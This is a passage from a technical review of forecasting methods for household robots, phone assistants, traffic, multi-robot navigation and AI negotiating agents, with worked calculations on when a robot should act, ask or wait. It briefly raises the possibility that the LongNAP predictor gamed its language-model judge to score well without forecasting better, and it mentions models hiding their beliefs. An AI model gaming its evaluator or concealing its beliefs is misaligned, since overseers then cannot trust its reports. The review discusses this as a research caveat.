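The two methods failed because their mistakes compounded. Once a robot has put a bowl in the wrong place, the kitchen no longer looks like any kitchen in the training data, and the next prediction is more likely to be wrong. Retraining can make this worse, since the new data include the robot's errors and the resident's attempts to fix them. Discarding the rejected moves from the training data didn't help. With the scripted resident, it lowered net savings by 14.3 percentage points, probably because the training data then looked even less like the home the robot was working in.

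The fall in F1 is real but somewhat smaller than it looks. Even the oracle scored only 0.617 with the LLM resident, because people often move several things within one time step and a robot acting one step ahead cannot get to all of them. SLaTe-PRO's 0.216 and GAP's 0.388 should therefore be compared with a ceiling of about 0.6.

GAP saved 17.7% of moves, which is 40% of what the oracle saved. Patel and Chernova print one day's log, which contains 68 moves. On such a day, GAP would save the resident about 12 moves and disrupt about 8. It would help overall only if coping with a disrupted move takes less effort than about one and a half ordinary moves, which isn't the case if the resident spends five minutes looking for her keys. For SLaTe-PRO, the threshold is about a tenth of a move.

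GAP held up better partly because its goals still apply when the resident changes plans slightly. If the resident makes cereal at the counter because the robot left the bowl there, the goal is still breakfast. GAP also avoids repeating moves that the resident has just rejected. About a quarter of its moves prepared for a later goal. With the LLM resident, these were right 53% of the time, compared with 62% for moves towards the current goal.

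No real people took part in these experiments. The results also depend heavily on which simulated resident is used, since STREAK saved 20.3% of moves with the scripted one. The LLM resident was instructed to minimise its own effort and to undo a move only if leaving the object there would cause harm or if it had no foreseeable use for the object. It never got annoyed or switched the robot off, as someone who dislikes having their things moved might. Patel and Chernova give every action the same weight, so moving a spoon counts as much as moving a full pan. Their simulated resident also cannot take up new goals with the time the robot saves, which leaves out one of the main benefits in their own definition. The language model alone did poorly, but this is weak evidence about current models because the model used was GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024.

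The experiment shows that scores on recordings can rank methods in the wrong order. STREAK beat SLaTe-PRO on recordings but did far worse with the LLM resident.

### Cheaper forecasts and faster learning

Simple counting predicts routines well. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub, 2026) introduced GLOBE, which counts which activities and objects have followed each other. It finds the longest stretch of recent history that also occurred earlier and predicts what usually came next. When its confidence in the next object falls below 0.5, a language model chooses among the most likely candidates.

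On HOMER+, GLOBE scored an F1 of 0.73, against 0.74 for SLaTe-PRO. These F1 scores use a different definition from Patel and Chernova's. Counting alone scored 0.72, so the language model added almost nothing on clean data. GLOBE trained in 8 seconds, compared with more than three hours for SLaTe-PRO, so a robot could use it to relearn a household's habits every night.

Gonzalez and colleagues also had a language model invent disturbances, such as a dog pushing a cup across the room or a toddler carrying off a spoon. GLOBE scored higher than SLaTe-PRO under all of them, by 0.20 with pets but only 0.05 with toddlers. However, all of these scores come from recordings, the kind of test that earlier made SLaTe-PRO look better than it was. The only trial on a real robot was a single demonstration with coffee.

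A robot new to a home doesn't have months of data to learn from. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, tried to learn a routine within days. Their procedural assistance memory is a written description of one person's routine, divided into phases such as preparing a meal, eating and working. Each phase has its own rules because the same sight can call for different help. If the robot sees an empty bowl before breakfast, it should bring the cereal, but after breakfast it should clear the table. Every night a multimodal model uses the day's video to revise the description. For example, if the person poured cereal and then fetched milk, the model might add a rule to bring milk as soon as the cereal comes out.

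Over five days, the delay before the system predicted the right task fell from about 5 s to about 1 s. When the person switched to a different routine, with vitamins instead of cereal, the system at first did worse with its old memory than with no memory, but it recovered after one nightly update.

The system also became more likely to propose a task when no help was needed. It correctly did nothing in 90% of those moments on the first day, but in only 74% by the fifth. The fifth day's video had 118 seconds in which the robot should have stayed still, and it would have proposed a task in about 31 of them. Lee and colleagues note that in ambiguous moments it is often best to ask, which their system cannot do. They studied one person, one desk and six tasks, and scored the forecasts on recorded video. The robot arm also sometimes failed to carry out the tasks. It delivered the cereal in nine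 of ten attempts and the milk in three of ten.

### Forecasting what people do on their phones

Phones and computers record behaviour in far more detail than any household robot can. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, covering about 1,800 hours of use in March and April 2021. A multimodal model turned the 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds.

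Their predictor, LongNAP, reads the last 16 actions and forecasts the next 8. It therefore looks only about two minutes ahead, although its memory can go back weeks. It works in two stages:

1. It writes a short note about what the person seems to be doing and uses the note as a search query. The search returns earlier notes about the same person, along with what they were doing at the time.
2. It writes a second note that takes the retrieved material into account, then predicts the next actions.

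Suppose a researcher has just opened critical reviews of her paper. Without any history, the obvious forecast is that she will start revising. If the search turns up notes that she usually divides up such work over Slack, a messaging app, the better forecast is that she will open Slack and write to her co-authors.

Training needs no further labelling, because the log records what the person did next. LongNAP makes four attempts at each forecast. Another language model scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the person's real actions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely. LongNAP saves the best note in its memory for later searches.

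Shaikh and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more from the judge as a good match. One forecast scored 0.6 for predicting that someone would open a dashboard of experiment results and adjust a chart, when they actually opened the dashboard, clicked on a different chart and switched to another program. A forecast of music videos for someone who was analysing experiments scored 0.

LongNAP averaged 0.38 when trained separately for each person. The best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the person's past, averaged 0.27. In a test on five people, removing the notes lowered LongNAP's score to 0.30, and removing the search lowered it to 0.32. Some people are much easier to forecast than others. For one participant, who used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, LongNAP scored 0.46 and Gemini scored 0.42.

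Only 17.1% of LongNAP's forecasts were good matches. The share rose to 36.3% when the researchers took the best of 20 attempts. A more useful figure is the 26% share in the tenth of cases where LongNAP's repeated attempts agreed most closely. Even its most confident forecasts, then, were usually wrong in some important respect. But a good match requires getting most of a sequence of eight actions right, and an assistant might need only one of them to be right.

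LongNAP may have learned to score well with the judge without forecasting better, since the same judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores. Two of the researchers compared forecasts without using the judge's scores and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of pairs, which is reassuring, though outside raters would have been better. Higher accuracy is probably possible now, because LongNAP uses a small model from 2025 and its training stopped before the scores levelled off.

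Shaikh and colleagues also built SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's forecasts to an agent that can operate a computer. They point out that the agent can act on a correct forecast and still do something the user doesn't want. People who habitually procrastinate, for example, may not want a machine that procrastinates for them.

Consumer agents already act unprompted. OpenAI launched its Dots in September 2026, and Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that the company extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December. When a Dot has no assigned task, it does its own research in the user's connected apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. In that mode it can read but cannot send messages or change anything, so a wrong guess about what the user wants does little damage.

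### When to act, ask or wait

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described how a program could decide whether to act for a user by comparing the expected benefits and drawbacks. His example was LookOut, which read a user's email and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on that probability.

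The calculation for a robot needs the probability *p* that the person wants the help, and three costs. *M* is the cost of missing a chance to help, *W* is the cost of help that nobody wanted, and *Q* is the cost of a question. The expected costs are:

$$\text{wait: } pM \qquad \text{act: } (1-p)W \qquad \text{ask: } Q$$

The cost of asking assumes that the person knows the answer and that the robot can still help in time.

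Take a resident who often makes tea at four. Getting everything out herself takes her 60 seconds. If the robot makes tea and she doesn't want any, clearing up takes her 90 seconds. Answering a question costs her 10 seconds of attention. The expected costs in seconds are then:

| Probability that she wants tea | Wait | Act | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 81 | 10 | Wait |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 10 | Ask |
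| 70% | 42 | 27 | 10 | Ask |
| 95% | 57 | 4.5 | 10 | Act |

The robot should wait if the chance that she wants tea is below 17% (*Q/M*), ask if it is between 17% and 89% (1 − *Q/W*), and act if it is higher. A robot that cannot ask, like the one with the procedural memory, should act above 60%, which is *W*/(*W* + *M*). It will therefore sometimes make tea when the chance that she wants it is only about 60%.

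The harm from a question or a mistake can change the robot's best choice as much as the forecast does. If she is asleep and a question would be as bad for her as losing 40 seconds, asking is never the best choice. If a mistake in throwing away a pile of papers would set her back an hour, the robot should throw them away only when the forecast is above 99.7%. A forecast of 26%, like LongNAP's most confident ones, would justify a question about tea but nothing more. All of these thresholds assume that forecasts stated at 89% are right 89% of the time, and many predictors are not that well calibrated.

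Waiting also gives the robot time to learn more. If making tea takes five minutes, the robot can put off the decision until 15:55, and by then she may have walked into the kitchen or put her coat on. Horvitz also recommends doing less when the goal is unclear. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the most relevant week. Similarly, the robot might fill the kettle without switching it on.

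A person may also want the result without wanting the robot's help. *PRISM* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should speak up, estimates the probability of each separately. If there is an 80% chance that the resident wants tea, and a 70% chance that she would accept it from a robot if she does, *p* is 56%. PRISM also uses its slower, more compute-intensive reasoning only for cases close to the threshold, where it is most likely to change the decision.

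Asking a person helps only if they know the answer. *Vision* (2026) argues that an assistant should consider what it is uncertain about and whether a question would settle it. The resident can say whether she takes milk, but at noon she may not know whether she will want tea at four.

The time a person spends answering questions also adds up. Ten seconds is reasonable for one question but too long for the fortieth that day. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore limits the number of questions an agent may ask in a session and penalizes each one according to how demanding and how justified it is.

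An agent should not take some actions without permission, however confident its forecast is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) rules out any action with outside effects unless the agent knows that it has permission, though the agent may ask for it. Similarly, Ortiz reports that Dots need the user's approval for purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature.

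## Forecasting vehicles, other robots and AI agents

In some ways a car is easier to forecast than a pedestrian, because it cannot step sideways or turn round on the spot, and the road limits it to a few sensible routes. A car doing 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² will be between 12 m and 34 m further on after two seconds, and probably still in its lane. Traffic rules narrow the possibilities further, but less reliably than physics does. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* lists speeding, turning from the wrong lane and running red lights among the violations a predictor must allow for.

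Robots are bound by physics too, and they can also announce where they are going. A forecaster may be able to ask a software agent, such as a program that negotiates prices, what it would do, or run a copy of it on the same situation. But a software update can change every robot of one make overnight, unlike people in a building, who change their habits one by one. The forecasts for all of those robots may then go wrong at once.

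### How a traffic forecaster works

Many current traffic forecasters are neural networks with two parts, an encoder that summarizes the scene and a decoder that generates possible futures. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe one from the self-driving car company Waymo:

1. The encoder reads the map as a collection of line segments. It also reads the last 5 s of traffic-light states and of each road user's position, heading, speed and size.
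2. For each of eight road users, the decoder draws a small movement, called a motion token, from a probability distribution. Each token covers half a second.
3. The decoder takes these movements into account and draws the next half-second, and so on up to 11 s ahead.
4. The software runs the decoder 64 times to get a range of futures and groups them into 12 representative trajectories per road user, each with a probability.

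In symbols, the probability of a whole future is

$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{8} p(a_t^m \mid A_1,\dots,A_{t-1},S)$$

where *S* is the scene, a_t^m is the movement of road user *m* in step *t*, and A_t is the set of all eight movements in that step. Within one half-second, the movements are independent of each other, but each depends on everything that all eight road users did before.

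Because road users' movements depend on one another, their futures are joint, meaning that the movements fit together. Suppose a red car and a blue car are merging into one lane and either is equally likely to go first. A predictor that treats the cars separately gives each a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying these chances gives a 25% chance that both go and collide, and a 25% chance that both hold back. A joint forecast can instead contain only two futures, red first and blue first, at 50% each.

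### Results on the driving benchmarks

Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* benchmark tests forecasts of the next 8 s for two interacting road users, given 1 s of history. A forecast may include up to six joint futures, each with a confidence score.

Each recorded scene has only one ending, so a network trained on recordings to predict six often produces near-copies of the same one. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) had their network predict the endings in order, with each prediction depending on those before it. During training, they credited the earliest prediction that came close enough to the real ending, which pushed later predictions to cover other possibilities.

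This method won Waymo's 2025 contest. Its average displacement error was 0.77 m and its final displacement error was 1.69 m, based on the best of six predicted futures and averaged over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 s. The best rival had a final error of 2.09 m, and Waymo's simple baseline had one of 5.03 m. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open.

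In 38% of cases, none of the six predicted futures was close enough for both road users, even though the errors look small. The tolerance is fairly generous, at 6 m along the direction of travel and 3 m to the side for a fast vehicle at 8 s. On Waymo's benchmark for single road users, an earlier version of the method missed only 12% of the time. Pairs are harder partly because both forecasts have to be right in the same future. They are also harder because Waymo picked scenes with interesting behaviour, so ordinary traffic should be easier.

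The confidence scores only have to rank the futures correctly. They need not add up to 1, so a planner cannot treat a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance.

Larger models forecast better. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with up to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the recorded movements, fell with the computing budget *C* roughly as

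$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

with *b* negative. The constant L_∞ is a floor that more computing cannot lower, and the largest models seemed to be approaching it. The floor may be the true unpredictability of traffic, but it could also come from too little data or from the simplified sensor information that the models received. For a given training budget, the best forecaster was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be, which is useful for software that has to run in a car.

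After brief extra training, the researchers also had each model control a car in 30 s simulations where some of the other road users could react. A run failed if the car caused a collision or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as the computing budget grew, so better scores on recordings went with better driving.

In the household experiment, by contrast, good scores on recordings did not mean good help. The results probably differ because Baniodeh and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of one design, while the household experiment compared different designs. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier driving studies, which also compared different designs, found that scores on recordings predicted driving performance poorly. A better score on recordings is therefore decent evidence of better performance when a developer enlarges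 a model, but much weaker evidence when choosing between two suppliers.

### Simulated road users

Developers testing driving software need simulated road users who respond to it. Cars in a replayed recording don't react, so if the car under test brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind will drive into it.

Waymo's *Sim Agents* is a benchmark for such simulations. Each entry simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times for everyone in the scene, and the realism score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is under those 32 simulations. *TerraZero* (2026) gives the score's weights as 45% for interactions such as collisions and distances, 35% for keeping to the road and obeying traffic lights, and 20% for speed and acceleration. Waymo requires entrants to keep the model of other road users separate from the model of the self-driving car, so that the model of other road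 users would, in principle, still work with a new release of the car's software.

Simulators now score almost as high on this scale as real recordings. In results collected by *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), constant velocity scores 0.399, the best simulator 0.786, and the real recordings 0.833. The best simulator therefore closes about 89% of the gap between constant velocity and real behaviour. *RLFTSim* (2026) reports 0.7867 after training with reinforcement learning on the realism score itself, which is not meaningfully different from the 0.7865 that *AutoWorld* (2026) reports from imitating recordings alone.

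A simulator can score well even if some of its drivers behave oddly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, trace some of this odd behavior to how companies collect the data. When a driver brakes for an obstacle that the recording car cannot see, the recording shows a car stopping for no apparent reason, and a simulator trained on it learns to do the same. The researchers trained a second model to judge whether each possible next move made sense in the full scene, and used it to steer the simulator. Collisions fell by 31% and traffic violations by 33%. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns more generally that the most accurate predictors can behave unsafely when used as simulated road users.

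### Two robots at a doorway

Forecasting is harder when the other agent is forecasting too. Robot A's best move depends on what robot B will do, which depends on what B predicts A will do, which depends on B's estimate of what A predicts B will do, and so on without end.

*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys what happens when robots meet in tight spaces such as doorways and corridors. Two identical robots at a narrow doorway may block each other indefinitely, or keep starting and stopping at the same time, unless something breaks the symmetry between them.

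To see why, suppose each robot can go or wait, and score each outcome by the seconds lost. If both go, they jam in the doorway and lose 20 s each. If one goes and the other waits, the one that waits loses 3 s. If both wait, they lose 5 s each and then have to choose again. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −20, −20 | 0, −3 |
| A waits | −3, 0 | −5, −5 |

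Suppose A predicts a 50% chance that B will go. Going would then delay A by 10 s on average and waiting would delay it by 4 s, so A waits. B runs the same software, makes the same forecast and also waits. Five seconds later nothing has changed, so they both wait again.

More confident forecasts do not help. If each robot is certain that the other will wait, both go, and if each is certain that the other will go, both wait. In both cases, the robots make their forecasts false by acting on them.

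A robot can end the regress by reasoning only to a fixed depth. A level-0 robot simply goes. A level-1 robot assumes the other is level 0, so it waits. A level-2 robot assumes the other is level 1, so it goes. This works if A is at level 1 and B is at level 2. But two robots with the same software are at the same level, so they both go or both wait.

Another way is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither robot can do better by changing only its own. The doorway has two simple equilibria, one where A goes and B waits and one where B goes and A waits, but the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. In a third, both robots choose at random. If *q* is the probability that B goes, going and waiting cost A the same when

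$$20q = 3q + 5(1-q), \qquad q = \tfrac{5}{22} \approx 23\%$$

If two robots each forecast a 23% chance that the other will go, the forecast stays correct when both act on it, but the outcome is poor. Both wait 60% of the time and both go 5% of the time, and each loses 4.5 s on average. A robot that always gave way would lose at most 5 s, and only 3 s if the other always went.

Agents that share their plans don't have to guess what the others will do. For example, agent A might tell agent B that it will be in the doorway from four to seven seconds from now. B then waits and loses three seconds, while A loses none. A has no reason to change its plan, because going through is its best move once B is waiting.

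If both robots simultaneously announce that they are going, they need a priority rule, such as letting the lower serial number go first. When both know the rule and each other's numbers, they don't need to announce anything. The average loss falls from 4.5 s to 1.5 s per robot. A rule that the nearer robot goes first is riskier, because each may measure itself as nearer.

If serial numbers decide which robot goes first, the same robot always has to wait. Chandra and colleagues describe auctions, in which robots bid for the right of way, as a fairer way to share delays. *Strategic Pseudo-Goal Perturbation for Deadlock-Free Multi-Agent Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2024) proposes that a robot slightly change its goal to break a deadlock once it detects one.

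Priority rules work only among machines that follow the same rule, and robots from three manufacturers in one hospital may not. Chandra and colleagues note that people at a doorway usually manage without a priority rule because one of them slows down just enough to let the other through. A robot could exploit this by moving first and making the person or driver give way, but it would then be influencing them as well as forecasting what they will do.

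### Warehouse robots with known destinations

Knowing every robot's destination is not enough to predict exactly where each robot will be. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, forecasts the movements of warehouse robots 60 s ahead. The most accurate of its four models predicts each robot's next action from its destination, the 30 nearest robots and the surrounding floor. Robots of the same type behave alike, so one model can serve them all. To turn the predicted actions into a forecast, the software reserves the floor space each robot needs, one robot at a time. A robot waits if the space it needs is already reserved for another.

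In tests on seven warehouse floors, the predicted positions were off by an average of 8.7 m. The error at a given moment is larger, because the researchers first aligned each forecast in time to match the real path as closely as possible. Small delays probably spread from robot to robot and add up over the minute. The congestion forecast was much better, with an error of 3.4% in the share of time that robots lost to delays caused by other robots. Such a forecast could help a warehouse route robots around a jam, but a worker could not use it to judge whether it is safe to step onto the floor.

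The model that treated the whole floor as an image had about nine times as many parameters as the best model, but its average position error was 25 m, so its larger size did not make up for its poor design.

### Forecasting the decisions of AI agents

Two robots that meet at a doorway can avoid a jam by announcing their plans, and both have reason to do so because a jam would delay them both. But a seller that announces the lowest price it would accept will probably get no more than that. Agents with conflicting interests may therefore withhold their plans, so they often have to forecast each other's actions from past behaviour.

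In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used two games to test how well AI agents' decisions can be predicted. In one, two agents bargained over how to split a sum of money, and in the other they negotiated the price of an item. The predictor had to forecast whether an agent would accept the current offer and what offer it would make next.

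The researchers trained their predictor on games between 13 leading language models and tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. The students all used small versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 but added their own prompts, control logic and fallback rules. The predictor received only the public state of the game, the conversation so far and up to 16 of the agent's earlier games. It had no access to the students' additions and could not question the agents.

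A small language model first read the game and the conversation. The software then combined the model's internal activations, rather than its answer, with facts such as the current offer and the round number. A separate statistical model, designed for data in tables, used this information to make the forecast. For comparison, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same games and asked it directly what the agent would do.

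The table shows how well each method predicted acceptance after 16 earlier games. The score, AUC, is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more likely to be accepted than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Bargaining | Price negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model with the language model's activations | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Statistical model without them | 0.791 | 0.803 |
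| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |

Gemini was much worse at predicting numbers. Its forecasts of the next offer in bargaining were less accurate than always guessing the average offer. When the agents were dividing $10,000, the full method was typically off by $473, compared with $552 without the activations. In price negotiation, the activations made no clear difference, because earlier offers already predicted the next one well.

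Seeing earlier games with the same agent greatly improved predictions. In bargaining, the score for predicting acceptance rose from 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 after 16. Shapira and colleagues counted each new version of a team's program as a separate agent. If an update changes an agent thoroughly, the score falls back to about 0.67 until the predictor has seen new games.

An agent's answers to questions can also help forecast its decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single hidden belief, such as how likely the model considers some event, could explain both the probabilities that a language model states and the decisions it makes. The decisions of more capable models more closely followed a rule of acting whenever the belief passed a threshold. Less capable models were noisier, and when the observer had not seen a kind of decision before, forecasts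 were significantly less accurate for these models than for more capable ones. Language models may therefore become easier to forecast as they improve, at least when they have no reason to hide what they believe.

A forecaster can also build its own imitation of an agent and run it to predict what the agent will do. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), the imitation is a program that a language model writes to reproduce the agent's observed behaviour.

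There is still little evidence on how well today's language models predict one another. Shapira and colleagues asked only one model directly for predictions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models. Most of the agents it had to predict were built on the same family of models, which may have made them easier for it to predict. The games had fixed rules and known payoffs, unlike real markets, and the forecasts covered only the next move. An agent planning a whole negotiation would need to forecast several moves, each depending on its own replies.

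## Measuring how far a forecast can be trusted

A forecast is calibrated if events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. The tea-making robot relies on calibration when it acts without asking the resident, which it does when its forecast is above 89%. If only 75% of its "90%" forecasts come true, acting without asking takes up 22.5 seconds of her time on average, compared with 10 seconds for a question.

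To check calibration, a developer can collect 100 forecasts of about 90% and count how many came true. Even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated, the count can easily fall between 84 and 96, so 100 forecasts are too few to reliably distinguish 90% from 85%. Other measures of quality do not replace this check. For example, the AUC score for AI agents' decisions depends only on how a method ranks the offers, so it would stay the same if the method halved every probability.

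Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If one visitor in five uses door A, a forecast that gives every visitor a 20% chance of using it is perfectly calibrated but gives no information specific to the visitor now in view.

### Are pedestrian predictors calibrated?

Many pedestrian predictors output a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over positions for each future moment. It has a mean μ, which is the most likely position, and a covariance matrix Σ, which sets the size and shape of the ellipses around it. If the distribution is right, the ellipse at *k* standard deviations contains the true position *x* with probability

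$$P\big((x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu) \le k^2\big) = 1 - e^{-k^2/2}$$

This gives 39% for one standard deviation, 86% for two and 99% for three. (The more familiar 68% and 95% apply to one dimension.)

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) compared these percentages with what people did in four recorded scenes. For Social-LSTM, a neural network from 2016, the largest ellipse contained 89% of true positions on average instead of 99%, so people were outside it about ten times as often as the forecast implied. The smallest ellipse contained too many, 54% instead of 39%. This is probably because most people keep walking steadily while a few do something quite different, and a single Gaussian cannot fit both groups.

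Calibration gets worse in unfamiliar places. For a newer network, DSTIGCN, the average gap between stated and observed percentages was 11 points when researchers trained and tested it in the same scene. The gap grew to 20 points when they trained the network on the other three scenes instead. Changing the training objective to penalize this gap reduced it to 6 points in familiar scenes and 15 in unfamiliar ones.

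Better calibration reduced a simulated robot's collisions with the recorded pedestrians in ten of sixteen comparisons and increased them in five. In one scene, the new training raised DSTIGCN's average position error from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, but the collision rate fell from 20% to 9%, probably because the wider ellipses kept the robot further from people. The robot also took twice as long to reach its goal.

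A robot therefore cannot safely rely on a predictor's own probabilities to decide how close it may come to a person. It can widen its forecasts when the person does something unexpected, allow for everything the person could physically do, or add a margin based on the predictor's past errors.

### Model confidence: widening the forecast after a surprise

Forecasts from the noisy-rational model depend heavily on β, the number that sets how reliably a person takes the better action. With β = 1, three steps towards door A gave a 95% probability that the man wanted that door. With β = 0.2, the same three steps give only 65%, because each step multiplies the odds by 1.22 instead of 2.72.

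Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use β as a measure of how well the model explains the person, rather than of how rational the person is. They call it model confidence. The robot considers about ten possible values of β and updates the probability *b* of each whenever the person moves:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t; \beta)\, b_t(\beta)$$

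Suppose the robot considers only two values of β, 3 and 0.2, and initially gives them equal probability. It assumes that the man is going to door A, but he steps away from it. That step had a probability of 5% if β is 3 and 45% if β is 0.2, so the probability that β is 0.2 rises from 50% to 90%. The predicted chance that his next step is towards door A falls from 75% to 59%. Over several steps, this spreads the forecast across much more of the room.

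The update helps when the person's real goal is missing from the robot's list. If the man stops at the noticeboard on the way to door A, the noticeboard is still not on the list, but the robot no longer predicts with near certainty that he will walk on. The robot also moves the probabilities slightly back towards equal after each update, so old surprises gradually lose their effect.

For the original demonstration, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people. They replayed the walks while a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive method with two fixed values of β, 0.05 and 10:

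- When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, all three methods did about equally well.
- When people walked round a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive method generally kept the drone further away from them and also got it to its goal sooner.
- When people went on to a goal that was not on the robot's list, the distances were similar, but the adaptive method was several seconds faster.

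The two fixed values are extremes, so the experiment does not show how much the adaptive method gains over a sensible value between them. The method also assumes that people do not react to the robot. The experiment cannot test this assumption because it uses replayed recordings, in which people cannot react.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022) later applied the idea to neural networks in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*. They divided the covariance of the network's forecast by β, which ranges from 1 down to 0.03, so at the lowest confidence the forecast is 5.8 times as wide in every direction. They tested this in simulation on two traffic scenes that they expected the network to get wrong. In one, a driver stopped in the right-hand lane made a U-turn in front of a self-driving car travelling at 21 m/s. With the confidence update, the car detected the possible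 collision 52 m before the stop line and stopped with moderate braking. Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 m before the line and crashed despite braking as hard as it could.

This shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest value of β by hand on the same two scenes. At full confidence, their forecast allows for only the middle 7.5% of the network's distribution over steering and acceleration at each moment. They chose 7.5% to match the size of the regions in earlier work, so it does not correspond to any particular level of safety.

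The robot cannot lower its confidence until the person has done something unexpected. If someone walks steadily towards door A and then jumps sideways, the robot gets no warning, and its forecast is narrowest just before the jump.

### Reachable sets: everything the person could do

A reachable set contains all the positions an agent could occupy by a given time under stated limits on its motion. It doesn't depend on what the person wants, so it cannot be wrong about their intentions. For a person who can move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, the set after 5 s is a circle with a radius of 8 m. The radius grows in proportion to time and the area to its square:

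| Time ahead | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.6 m | 8 m² |
| 5 s | 8 m | 200 m² |
| 20 s | 32 m | 3,200 m² |
| 60 s | 96 m | 29,000 m² |

According to Zhu and colleagues, the recordings from the Japanese shopping centre cover about 900 m². One person's circle is larger than that after 11 s, so a robot could not stay out of every visitor's circle for the next minute, even by standing still.

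Walls can keep the set of positions a person could reach small enough to use. In the 40 m corridor, the robot needs 12 s to reach the side passage. Someone coming from the other end at up to 1.6 m/s covers at most 19.2 m in that time, which leaves 8.8 m between them. The robot will therefore reach the passage first, so it doesn't need to forecast what the person will do.

This certainty depends on the speed limit. A person running at 3 m/s would meet the robot after 10 s, when the robot was still 2 m short of the passage. Raising the limit to 3 m/s would cover runners but make every circle in the table 3.5 times as large.

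Researchers have tried to use data to shrink reachable sets. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Using Transformer-based Behavior Clustering and Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Fragkedaki, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) groups recorded walks at a large intersection in Tianjin by similarity. The software then matches each new pedestrian to the nearest group and computes a reachable set from that group's motion alone. This set can miss the person's actual path if the match is wrong or the person starts to behave differently. Including more groups makes the set safer but larger.

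*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) combines reachable sets with a probabilistic model. It drops actions whose probability under the model is below a cut-off and treats all the others as equally possible. Suppose the cut-off is 10% and the man is thought to want door A. A step away from the door has a probability of 5% with β = 3, so the set leaves it out, but 27% with β = 1, so the set includes it. Small errors in the model's probabilities affect the set only if they move an action across the cut-off. However, the set no longer covers everything the person could do.

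*HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) uses the full set of positions a person could reach, but lets a drone's own reachable set overlap with it, provided that the drone's set never lies entirely inside the person's. The drone can then still escape whatever the person does. It uses a forecast of the person's movements to fly efficiently, but the safety rule uses only the person's current position and limits on their speed and acceleration. A bad forecast can therefore make the drone slow or clumsy, but not unsafe. The guarantee assumes that the drone measures the person's joints without error, but camera measurements always contain some error.

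A slow robot on the ground cannot satisfy even this rule for long. If the person's top speed is *v_p*, the robot's is *v_r*, and they start a distance *d* apart, everything the robot can reach lies inside the person's circle once

$$(v_p - v_r)\,t \ge d$$

If a person moves at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves at 1.0 m/s and they start 3 m apart, a person trying to catch the robot could do so after 5 s, wherever it went. From then on, the rule would forbid every plan.

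Computing reachable sets can also be slow, especially when the model of the person's motion is uncertain. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) computes only how far the person could get in the direction that matters, such as towards the side where the robot plans to pass, which was about three times faster than computing the full set.

### Split conformal prediction: a margin from past errors

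Split conformal prediction sizes a region around a forecast using the predictor's errors on held-out data, meaning recordings kept separate from the training data. It works with any predictor, from a constant-velocity model to a large neural network, and does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, summarize the standard procedure for robots:

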